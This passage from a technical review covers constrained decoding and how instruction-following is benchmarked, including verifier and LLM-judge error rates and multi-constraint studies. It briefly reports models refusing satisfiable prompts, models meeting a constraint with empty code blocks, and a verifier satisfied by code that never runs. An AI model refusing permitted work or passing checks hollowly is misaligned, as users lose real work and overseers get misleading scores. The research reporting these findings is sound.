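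Suppose the first sample in the two-token example is AB. The model gave the permitted B a probability of 0.01, so the estimate for A falls from 1 to 0.01. The probability that the next sample starts with A is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or 8.3%. Once BB has also appeared, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 and the probability of A becomes the correct 9.1%. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values. They also report that on program synthesis and grammatical analysis, the outputs become more likely under the model's own probabilities as samples accumulate.

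A realistic grammar has far more paths, and the learning can take too long to be useful. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, compared ASAp with ordinary masking on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured distortion by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over texts drawn from the correct distribution, where p is a text's correct probability and q is its probability under the method. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. With a cap of 100 samples per grammar, ASAp came closer to the correct distribution than masking on only three of the 14. Özgü and colleagues write that running ASAp to convergence was infeasible.

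The same measurements suggest that masking usually distorts much less than it does in the two-token example, where the divergence is about 1.8 (using natural logarithms). On the 14 grammars, the divergence under masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. These figures cover only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 free samples from the model, so they may miss some of the distortion.

Özgü and colleagues propose a correction called SHIM that needs less computation. They sample 1,000 unconstrained texts from the model and record whether each is valid. They use these to train a small statistical model that estimates h from the parser's current state and the next token. The masking engine already tracks that state, so the correction adds little computation. On average, SHIM's divergence was less than a quarter of masking's. Its simplest full version took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97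 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. It was faster than masking, probably because it avoids beginnings that force a long completion. The results for database queries were less clear, because there were only four test queries and ordinary masking had the lowest divergence on one of them.

Other methods balance speed and accuracy differently. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as versions of one procedure. When the model picks an invalid token, masking goes back one step and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model was uncertain. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

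Part of the problem has an exact solution for diffusion language models, which fill in all positions of a text over several rounds. Within a round, the model predicts each position independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that a program can therefore combine these predictions with an automaton and draw valid texts in exactly the right proportions. The proof covers only the predictions of a single round.

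### Do forced formats harm reasoning?

A required format might also make a model worse at the task. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared free answers with answers from a provider's JSON mode, answers prompted with format instructions, and free answers that the model then converted to the format. It reports that strict formats can lower scores on reasoning tasks but raise them on classification, where a fixed set of answers prevents some errors. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a medical diagnosis task in JSON mode. Converted answers scored nearly the same as free ones, apart from a few conversion errors by Llama 3 8B.

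The company .txt, which develops Outlines, disputed the finding. It objected that the structured and free answers had come from different prompts, and reported no loss when the prompts matched. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable, because a format can lower scores for reasons unrelated to masking. Models often solve a problem better if they write out intermediate steps, since each step becomes part of the input for the next. A form with only an "answer" field leaves no room for those steps, and a form with "answer" before "explanation" puts them too late to help. The remedy for both is a text field for reasoning before the answer.

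Enforcing a rule can even improve reasoning. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues used 293 school mathematics problems for which TULU2's solutions had left out some of the given numbers. Requiring every given number to appear in the working raised accuracy on these problems from 24.9% to 28.3%.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that constrained decoding harms reasoning. It is still safer to mask only the final answer, as in the 2025 method Papay and Klinger point to, and the conversion results suggest that this loses little.

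### What the guarantee covers

A mask guarantees only the rule as programmed, as with the blocked words in the Taboo experiment. The automaton in the JSON example ensures that "x" is a whole number, but not that it is correct. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (Mousavi and Termehchy, 2023) points out that methods of this kind generally don't support rules about meaning. It also notes that a model's false belief about one thing can affect its answers about another, and that this is hard to detect while the model is writing.

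In the function-call experiment with the HMM and 16 candidates, every call followed the required format, but only 71.6% called the right function with the right arguments. The other 28.4% had the wrong function or wrong arguments, and a program that checks only the format would have carried them out.

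## How is rule-following measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

When the rules are only written in the prompt, the output must be checked afterwards to see whether it obeys them. Verifiers check form and LLM judges check meaning, and both make mistakes. Even with a faultless checker, the score depends on how the benchmark words its rules and counts failures.

### Checking form with a program

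IFEval set the pattern for measuring rule-following with automatic verifiers. Its 25 constraint types include keywords, length, language, capital letters, punctuation and format. For example, a prompt may ask for at least 400 words, exactly four bullet points, or no commas. Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts by attaching one to three random constraints to a simple task such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked every prompt by hand.

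Each response gets a strict and a loose check. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last sentence in bold. The bold formatting adds asterisks, so the strict check finds no exact match and fails the response. The loose check tests the original response and seven variants, which remove the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these, and it passes the response if any version passes. Removing the first line helps when a model opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also bring an overlong answer under a word limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. Under the loose check, the share of prompts for which GPT-4 met every constraint rose from 76.9% to 79.3%.

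Those scores are from 2023. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 newer models with the strict check. OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied every constraint in 95.9% of the prompts, and the five best proprietary models all scored above 93%. IFEval therefore no longer separates the strongest models well.

Some of the original test items were also faulty. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the program could count only the letters a to z. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the program checked for fewer than six. A third required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. Dong and colleagues corrected these items before testing. On the uncorrected version, such items could account for a small gap between two strong models, since one percentage point is about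 five prompts.

### How often the program is wrong

*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, reports an audit in which a person rechecked 100 verdicts by the scoring program without seeing what it had decided. The person and the program agreed on 92. In the other eight, the program had rejected a compliant answer, in one case because its word list lacked some connectives. The person overturned none of the program's 53 passes, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrong passes could still be around 5%.

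*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compares 19 verifiers with human labels. One verifier mistook the line that opens a code block for a title. After that error was corrected, 18 of the 19 matched the human labels on every output, with 15 to 31 outputs per verifier. The other, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 outputs.

Programs that check other kinds of work also tend to be too strict. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in verifiers for software tasks, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. A low score on a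 new benchmark is therefore a reason to read some of the rejected outputs.

Some verifiers are much too lenient. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of verifiers for AI agents, describes one that checks a statistical analysis by searching the script for five text patterns. A single line of code that never runs can satisfy the check.

### Building constraints from a grammar

IFEval's constraint types are a fixed list. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, instead wrote a grammar that generates constraints from two basic kinds. A count constraint sets how many units a text has or how often something occurs in it, and a position constraint sets what must stand at a given place. Both can apply to characters, words, sentences or paragraphs, and AND and OR join them. In simplified notation, one example is:

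count(words) = 10 ∧ word(3) = "soft" ∧ word(7) = "beach" ∧ word(10) = "math"

This asks for a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in the third, seventh and last places.

Values chosen at random could make a constraint impossible to satisfy, such as one requiring a grammatical two-word sentence that begins with "The". Yao and colleagues therefore took the numbers and words from existing texts with the right structure, which they found in Wikipedia, news articles and books. This ensures that every constraint has at least one natural solution, as do the rules that NRETM's developers took from existing stories.

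The dataset has 2,080 constraints across 13 structures. In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of them on average. It always began a sentence with a required word when asked to, but it ended one with a required word only 40% to 60% of the time. Ending with a required word is harder because the model has to write the whole sentence so that the word fits at the end.

A COLLIE success rate doesn't measure whether the generated sentence reads well. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), which uses COLLIE as a challenge set, scores coherence separately because constraints can make text less fluent.

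### Judging meaning with a checklist

A program can't reliably decide whether a letter sounds encouraging, so FollowBench (2024) uses a strong language model to judge such requirements. Its constraints cover content, situation, style, format and examples to imitate, and it adds them step by step to make the instructions harder. InFoBench (2024) has 500 instructions, each with a checklist, and the judging model decides whether the response meets each item. A checklist replaces one vague question about the whole response with several narrow ones and shows which requirement failed.

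*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics, which list up to 20 criteria for the final response in each conversation. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and a response succeeds only if it meets them all. GPT-5 scored 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%.

The experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary conversation and these figures don't estimate how often the models follow instructions in everyday use. He and colleagues also found that an off-the-shelf judge was not the best available for training a model with rubrics, so they trained their own. They kept o3-mini as the judge for the published scores because it is simple to use and others can repeat the test.

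### The same failures, different rates

AdvancedIF reports an all-constraints rate, the share of outputs that meet every constraint. This rate depends on how the failures are spread across outputs as well as on their number. For example, a model that produces four outputs with three constraints each and fails three constraints in total has met 75% of the constraints. Its all-constraints rate is also 75% if the three failures are in one output, but 25% if they are in three different outputs.

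Which kind of task looks hardest can depend on which of the two rates is used. The last column below shows an estimate of GPT-5's per-criterion rate on AdvancedIF, assuming that criteria fail independently and that every conversation has the average number of criteria.

| Where the instructions are | Average number of criteria | GPT-5, all criteria met | Estimated rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
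| In a single message | 7.44 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Carried over from earlier messages | 6.08 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| In the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) | 9.81 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

GPT-5 scores lowest on system prompts, but those conversations also have the most criteria. Instructions from earlier messages seem harder to follow per criterion, though this is an estimate because He et al. do not publish per-criterion rates.

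### Where judges err

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested verifiers on 820 outputs with known labels, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 broke at least one constraint. Every instruction combined a constraint a program can check, such as a word count, with one about tone or topic. The table shows the results for five verifiers, all based on GPT-4.1. The last column, calculated from the error counts, gives the share of outputs each verifier accepted, which would be 47.7% for a perfect verifier.

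| Verifier | Violating outputs accepted | Compliant outputs rejected | Share of all outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, with two examples in its prompt | 347 of 429 | 2 of 391 | 89.8% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 31.6% |
| Three judges with different roles, in discussion | 117 | 60 | 54.6% |
| One judgement per constraint, combined by a logic solver | 81 | 49 | 51.6% |
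| The same, with programs for countable constraints | 23 | 18 | 48.3% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 as a judge accepted four out of five violating outputs. Su and colleagues observed that it tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. With a different prompt, it became too strict and rejected almost half the compliant outputs. Measured compliance for the same texts would be about 90% with the first prompt and 32% with the second. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a third judge, which was prompted to give conservative verdicts. In a manual audit, every disagreement came from the judge being too strict, not from a real violation.

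The last row of the table is NSVIF, the system Su and colleagues propose. A language model first lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula that connects them. It then writes a short Python program to check each constraint such as a word count, and a narrow question for a judge to check each one about tone or topic. Finally, a logic solver combines the results according to the formula.

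Most of the violating outputs that NSVIF still accepted got through because GPT-4.1 changed the text when passing it to the checking program, and the changed version satisfied the rule. NSVIF rejected compliant outputs mostly because of wrong judgements about tone or topic.

NSVIF also needs a capable model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than a plain judge. GPT-4o-mini miscategorized constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions, and it might then check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". As a plain judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 90% of all outputs. This casts some doubt on studies that rely on it, such as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which uses it to grade FollowBench, although FollowBench's questions may be easier to judge than word counts.

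Su and colleagues tested their system on their own benchmark and chose tone and topic because people disagree less about them than about qualities such as clarity. Using programs for countable constraints should also help on other tasks, but judges will probably do worse on more subjective rules.

### The same rule in other words

A benchmark's score can depend on its phrasing even when the verifier judges every output correctly. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* tests this with 100 short questions whose answers must have exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered each question three times per phrasing, and the same program counted the words in every answer. The table gives average compliance for 11 of these models. The main analysis leaves out the two Gemini models because of problems with their saved outputs.

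| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

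Negative wording can't fully explain the differences, since the double negative in the first row does as well as the plain instruction. In a comparison of nine models, compliance was 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which contains no negation, and 54.9% for the plain form. Whether a phrasing helps or hurts also depends on the rule. "Avoid" phrasings lowered compliance for word counts and keywords but raised it for a JSON format, from 13.1% to 20.6%.

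The models did about 12 points worse with "no length other than N words" than with the plain instruction, even though all five human annotators agreed that the phrase required exactly N words. The models might have misunderstood the odder phrasings, but that may not fully explain their lower scores.

The wording also changed the ranking. Of the model pairs without ties, 24.1% swapped order between the plain form and "Use no word count except N", and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. The test limited answers to 120 tokens and switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, which left the models little room to plan, so the percentages don't show what they can do with more computation.

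### Ten versions of each prompt

Dong and colleagues varied the prompts more broadly in IFEval++, writing nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three slightly change the constraint or the task (for example, from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words"), and three add a harmless instruction as a distraction. The program doesn't check the added instruction, only the original constraints. The measure, called reliable@10, counts a case as passed only if the model passes all ten versions.

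GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but only 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions of each prompt. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the test, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%. Some drop is inevitable because passing ten versions is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently with probability 0.959, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score was higher, so its failures cluster in certain cases and it is quite stable on the others.

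The models' ranking changed here too. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on IFEval++. Of the prompt changes, rephrasing lowered GPT-5's score the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an extra instruction. The type of constraint mattered more. Averaged over six models, reliable@10 was 96.0% for including a title but 38.7% for writing entirely in capital letters.

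### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can also give different answers to the very same prompt when the program samples its tokens. If a response complies with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, usually written pass@k. The chance that all k succeed is p<sup>k</sup>, written pass^k. Two invented models with the same ordinary score show the difference:

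| Model | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies 80% of the time on every prompt | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Always complies on 80% of prompts, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first model is better for a user who can generate several answers and have a program pick one that follows the rules, while the second is better if every answer is used unchecked.

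Dong and colleagues tested four models on ten samples of the identical prompt and on ten different versions of it. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten samples for 85.6% of the prompts, but passed all ten versions for only 71.0%. The other three models also scored 12 to 18 points lower on the different versions. Random variation between runs therefore explains only part of the fall on IFEval++, and the changes to the prompts account for much of the rest.

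On IFEval++, the small model Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B's single-answer score when it was given three tries at each version of a prompt and only one had to pass. This result assumes a selector that never errs, because the same kind of program both picks and scores the answers. Extra tries help much less when the selector is a lenient judge. If half of a model's outputs comply and the judge errs as often as the plain GPT-4.1 judge did, only about 55% of the outputs the judge accepts will comply, however many times the model tries.

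### What the scores can support

A well-tested verifier can check exactly whether each output follows a rule about form, such as a word count, and anyone can reproduce and inspect the result. The resulting compliance rate is exact only for the wording and settings tested. A researcher would need to test several phrasings before claiming that one model follows word counts better than another.

A judge's verdicts on meaning are less exact, but they can still rank models. Suppose a judge accepts a share r of the compliant outputs and a share f of the violating ones. If a model's true compliance rate is c, the judge will report

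rc + f(1 − c) = f + (r − f)c

For the plain GPT-4.1 judge, r is 0.995 and f is 0.809. A model that complies 50% of the time would score 90.2%, and one that complies 70% of the time would score 93.9%. The two models would be ranked correctly, but both scores would be far too high, and the 20-point gap in compliance would shrink to 3.7 points.

Even the ranking of two models is reliable only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models' outputs. A judge that can't count words will favour a model that breaks length limits over one that gets the tone wrong. A small lead on a judged benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model follows rules better. Measuring the actual level of compliance requires having people label a sample of the outputs, estimating r and f from those labels, and solving the equation for c.

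## How many constraints can current models satisfy at once?

Each IFEval prompt contains only one to three constraints, and the best models score above 90% on the benchmark. Instructions for deployed systems are often longer. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, instructions average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints.

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that how many constraints a model can satisfy at once depends heavily on the kind of constraint. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfies two unusual format constraints together in fewer than half of its responses. On another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfies six constraints together at least half the time. When the requirements mostly concern content and tone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 satisfies 15 to 20 together in about half of a small set of tasks. None of these tests includes models released since September 2026, which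 may do better.

### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), draws the constraints from 36 types, each with its own verifier. A prompt with four constraints might ask for an essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program rejects the contradictory combinations it can detect, such as a total of 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each.

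With one constraint, the models complied in 70.7% of responses on average. As the number of constraints k grew, the per-constraint rate closely followed the formula

72.0% × 0.922<sup>k−1</sup>

which means that each added constraint lowered the rate by 7.8% of its current value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the average rates for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-constraints rate fell much faster. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of the individual constraints, but all eight in only 5.7% of responses. With twelve, the rates were 29.2% and 1.4%.

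| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Number at which fewer than half the responses satisfy everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
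| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 36.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

For 12 of the 15 models, the share of responses that satisfy every constraint falls below half at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva's fit for this share is a smooth curve that loses about 31% of its value with each added constraint, although she calls the collapse a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing. The curve has no breaking point, and GPT-5.5's limit of seven depends on choosing one half as the cut-off. If a developer needed 90% of responses to comply, 13 of the 15 models would fall short with a single constraint.

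### Missing tags, refusals and token limits

Some of these failures have more to do with formatting than with the constraints themselves. Models were told to put the final answer between a pair of tags so that the verifiers could ignore everything else. Without tags, a model can write an essay that avoids the letter "j" and then break the rule by adding a note that it has avoided "j". Twelve models used the tags in at least 90% of responses, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used them in 73%, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. When the tags were missing, the verifiers checked the whole response, including any reasoning in it, so these three models' scores partly reflect how often they used the tags.

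GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with an output limit of 4,096 tokens and second with a limit of 16,384. Vasileva used the higher limit for Opus's published score but kept the lower one for the other models, which makes the ranking somewhat uneven.

Models can also pass a constraint without meaningfully following it. One constraint requires a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the passes the models had written empty blocks.

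### Which constraints fail first

As Vasileva added constraints, models' compliance fell fastest for those on the overall shape of a text, such as an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Compliance with these fell by 7.3% of its starting rate per added constraint, compared with 3.6% for constraints on particular letters and words. Averaged over all prompt lengths, models avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time and included all the required words 80.1% of the time.

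Counts are harder to satisfy than keyword or comma rules, even when a model has only one constraint. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords in 98% of responses, left out commas in 100%, and wrote the right number of sentences in 73%.

Vasileva's verifiers also score how close a response comes to complying. A response with 48 words instead of 50 fails but scores 0.96. For some constraints, the average score is much higher than the pass rate. When every word had to be different, the average score was 78.6% but only 28.4% of responses passed. For required words, the gap was about 2 points. Compliance tended to deteriorate faster for constraints with larger gaps (rank correlation of −0.58 between gap and slope). Vasileva infers that models understand these constraints but can't follow them throughout the response.

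The evidence for that explanation is mixed. How hard a constraint is on its own predicts the decline almost as well, with a correlation of 0.57. Some constraints also leave little room for near-compliance, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean they require less attention. A ban on a letter and a ban on repeating any two-word sequence are clear exceptions. Both apply to the entire text and have large gaps, yet they kept 95% and 86% of their starting rates with eight or more constraints. For the letter ban, Vasileva found that 70.6% of the genuine violations occurred in the first fifth of the response. Models seem to break this rule early or not at all, which doesn't look like attention running out.

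### Constraints spread over a conversation

Vasileva's program removes only the contradictions she anticipated, so some of the longer lists may still be impossible to satisfy in practice. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once.

Each task started as a request from an existing dataset, stripped of its constraints. A language model then planned a conversation of 4 to 10 user messages about the topic. The messages included one to three constraints from IFBench, a 2025 benchmark with less familiar constraint types than IFEval's. The first constraint always appeared in the opening message, and any others came later. Only the final response counted, and it had to satisfy all the constraints.

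For each task, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant and wrote up to eight versions of the final response. Xu and colleagues kept the task if at least one version satisfied every constraint. A task that a model passes one time in ten has a 57% chance of being kept, so the remaining tasks are possible but can still be hard. After balancing the constraint types and conversation lengths, they had 1,245 tasks. They tested 14 models, which did not include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

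| Model | All satisfied, 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

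Each constraint is hard on its own, which is why these rates are so much lower than on IFEval. One requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 4 of 31 tasks, and no model outside the Gemini family ever did. Another requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. In a poem by Claude Opus 4.6, one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", so the whole response failed.

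The absolute scores also depend on which model did the filtering. Nearly all the models did better on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 kept than on those that GPT-5.4 kept, in one case by 12 points.

Most of the constraints in a second set of 1,471 tasks concern meaning, such as staying in character or writing for a certain audience. Programs check some of the constraints and LLM judges check the rest. Models satisfied 90.6% of individual constraints, but tasks had 6.8 constraints on average, and the share of tasks in which a model satisfied all of them ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second highest. On the 24 tasks with 15 to 20 constraints, Opus 4.6 still satisfied all of them 51.4% of the time.

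Opus 4.6 had some advantages on these tasks because it had written them, filtered out those it couldn't solve, and served as one of the three judges. It gave its own responses 82.0%, while GPT-5.5 gave them 73.3% and the open model GPT-OSS 120B gave them 74.2%. It came first under all three judges, but led Gemini by only 1.6 points under GPT-5.5.

Changing the judge moved each model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the responses were identical. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of items, but a single disagreement can change the verdict on a whole task. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

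### Do constraints fail independently?

Vasileva argues that constraints fail almost independently, so the all-constraints rate collapses simply because their separate chances multiply.

She tested this with the φ coefficient, which measures how strongly two constraints tend to fail in the same responses. It is 1 if they always fail together and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The most strongly correlated constraints depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, have a coefficient of 0.50 because a missing sentence breaks both.

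These small coefficients don't mean the failures are independent. With eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate is 40.7%, so if failures were independent, the all-constraints rate would be about 0.407<sup>8</sup>, or 0.075%. The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. GPT-5.5 satisfies individual constraints 80.2% of the time, so it would satisfy all eight 17% of the time if failures were independent, while most of the other models would almost never do so. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, which is much higher than 0.1% but still only about a quarter of the observed rate.

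Prompts also differ in difficulty, so multiplying average success rates can underestimate how often a model satisfies every constraint. Suppose half the prompts have three easy constraints, each with a 70% chance of success, and half have three hard ones, each with a 10% chance. The average rate is 40%, and 0.4<sup>3</sup> is 6.4%. But if failures within each prompt are independent, the model satisfies all three constraints on 34.3% of the easy prompts and 0.1% of the hard ones, or 17.2% of prompts overall.

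Weak correlations also matter when there are many constraints. In one simple statistical model, increasing the correlation between every pair of constraints from 0 to 0.067 raises the chance of satisfying all eight from below 0.1% to about 0.5%. Missing answer tags and refusals are likely sources of such correlations, since either can make many constraints fail at once.

The discrepancy remains within a single model that usually includes the tags. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six. If it satisfied each constraint independently at that rate, it would satisfy all six in 40% of prompts, but it did so in at least 50%.

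Vasileva reports that success rates exceeded those she predicted by assuming the constraints were independent, by 26 points with one constraint, 14 with four and about 1 with twelve. The first figure can't be evidence about independence, because a single constraint has no others to depend on. Her prediction appears to use success rates averaged over all prompt lengths, which are too low for short prompts and too high for long ones, so her figures probably overstate the excess with few constraints and understate it with many.

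ComplexIF shows the same pattern. The prediction below raises each model's per-constraint rate to the second or third power and then averages over the 14 models:

| Constraints | Average per-constraint rate | All satisfied, if independent | All satisfied, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 17.2% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 6.2% | 12.5% |

Most models keep about a third of their single-constraint success rate when given three constraints, regardless of how good they are. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 40.7% with one constraint to 15.3% with three, and Qwen3 32B falls from 16.4% to 4.2%. If the models satisfied each constraint independently at their single-constraint rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would satisfy all three 6.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 0.4% of the time.

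Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to tasks that are hard for every constraint in them. In the subset they analysed, no model solved 36.0% of the tasks and all the models solved 3.9%. The selection of tasks probably contributes too, because the filter keeps a set of three constraints only if a strong model has satisfied them together. It may also help explain why the per-constraint rate is higher with two or three constraints than with one, since an extra constraint shouldn't make the others easier. (Some types in the collection can't be combined with others and so appear only alone.)

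Selection also limits what Vasileva's coefficients can show. Her program rejected about 32% of the possible sets of four constraints and 98% of the sets of twelve, so low correlation among the remaining sets doesn't mean that constraints rarely conflict in ordinary requests. She also compared constraints only within prompts of the same length, so the coefficients can't detect an effect of length itself. The fall in the per-constraint rate from 70.7% to 29.2% suggests that a long list makes each item harder to satisfy.

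Choosing compatible pairs of constraints would probably not prevent the decline, since only one pair had a coefficient below −0.05. Multiplying average rates usually underestimates how often a model satisfies all the constraints, so testing the complete set together is more reliable.

### Planning, correction and extra attempts

Vasileva tried three ways of raising the number of constraints a model can satisfy, each on three models. In the first, the prompt told the model to plan before writing. A control prompt gave it the same number of tokens but no such instruction. With k constraints, the fitted per-constraint rate was 93.0% × 0.948<sup>k−1</sup> for the control and 90.2% × 0.952<sup>k−1</sup> with planning. For eight constraints, these formulas give 64.0% for the control and 63.9% with planning.

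A larger token limit helped DeepSeek V4 Pro without an instruction to plan. The model first fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

In the second experiment, each model checked and revised its own response. The rate of satisfying all constraints rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is approximate because some second attempts failed to run.

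In the third, the model made five attempts at each prompt and passed if any attempt satisfied every constraint. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, but they would have been 51 to 54 if the attempts had been independent. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate first fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

Vasileva concludes that a model tends to fail the same prompts from one attempt to the next.

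ComplexIF offers better evidence that reasoning before the answer helps. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of satisfying all constraints from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. The average response grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. For GPT-OSS 120B, which always reasons, the rate rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort.

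This is consistent with the planning experiment, because the control there had as much room as the planning version, and telling a model to plan is different from switching on reasoning it learned in training. The effect complicates the main comparison in ComplexIF, where the proprietary models reasoned and most of the open ones did not. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than the published results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6.

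### Do models forget constraints in a long conversation?

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 user messages. The share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 points per extra message, with a standard error of 0.46, which is consistent with no change. Models satisfied constraints given in the opening message as often as those given just before the final response.

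In SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the conversation grew, even with a single constraint, so length must have some effect of its own. Accuracy fell much further when they added several constraints over time.

The two results are compatible. The 95% confidence interval for the slope in ComplexIF runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per message. At the lower end, accuracy would fall by about 2 points between 4 and 10 messages, which is too small a loss for this experiment to detect. Between 4 and 50 messages, it would fall by 17 points.

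ComplexIF may also make constraints easier to remember than they are in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier assistant messages, and in at least one published example those messages follow the constraints stated so far, so the tested model can copy the pattern. In ordinary use, a model that had already broken a rule would have its own mistake in the conversation to copy.

### Constraints inside other constraints

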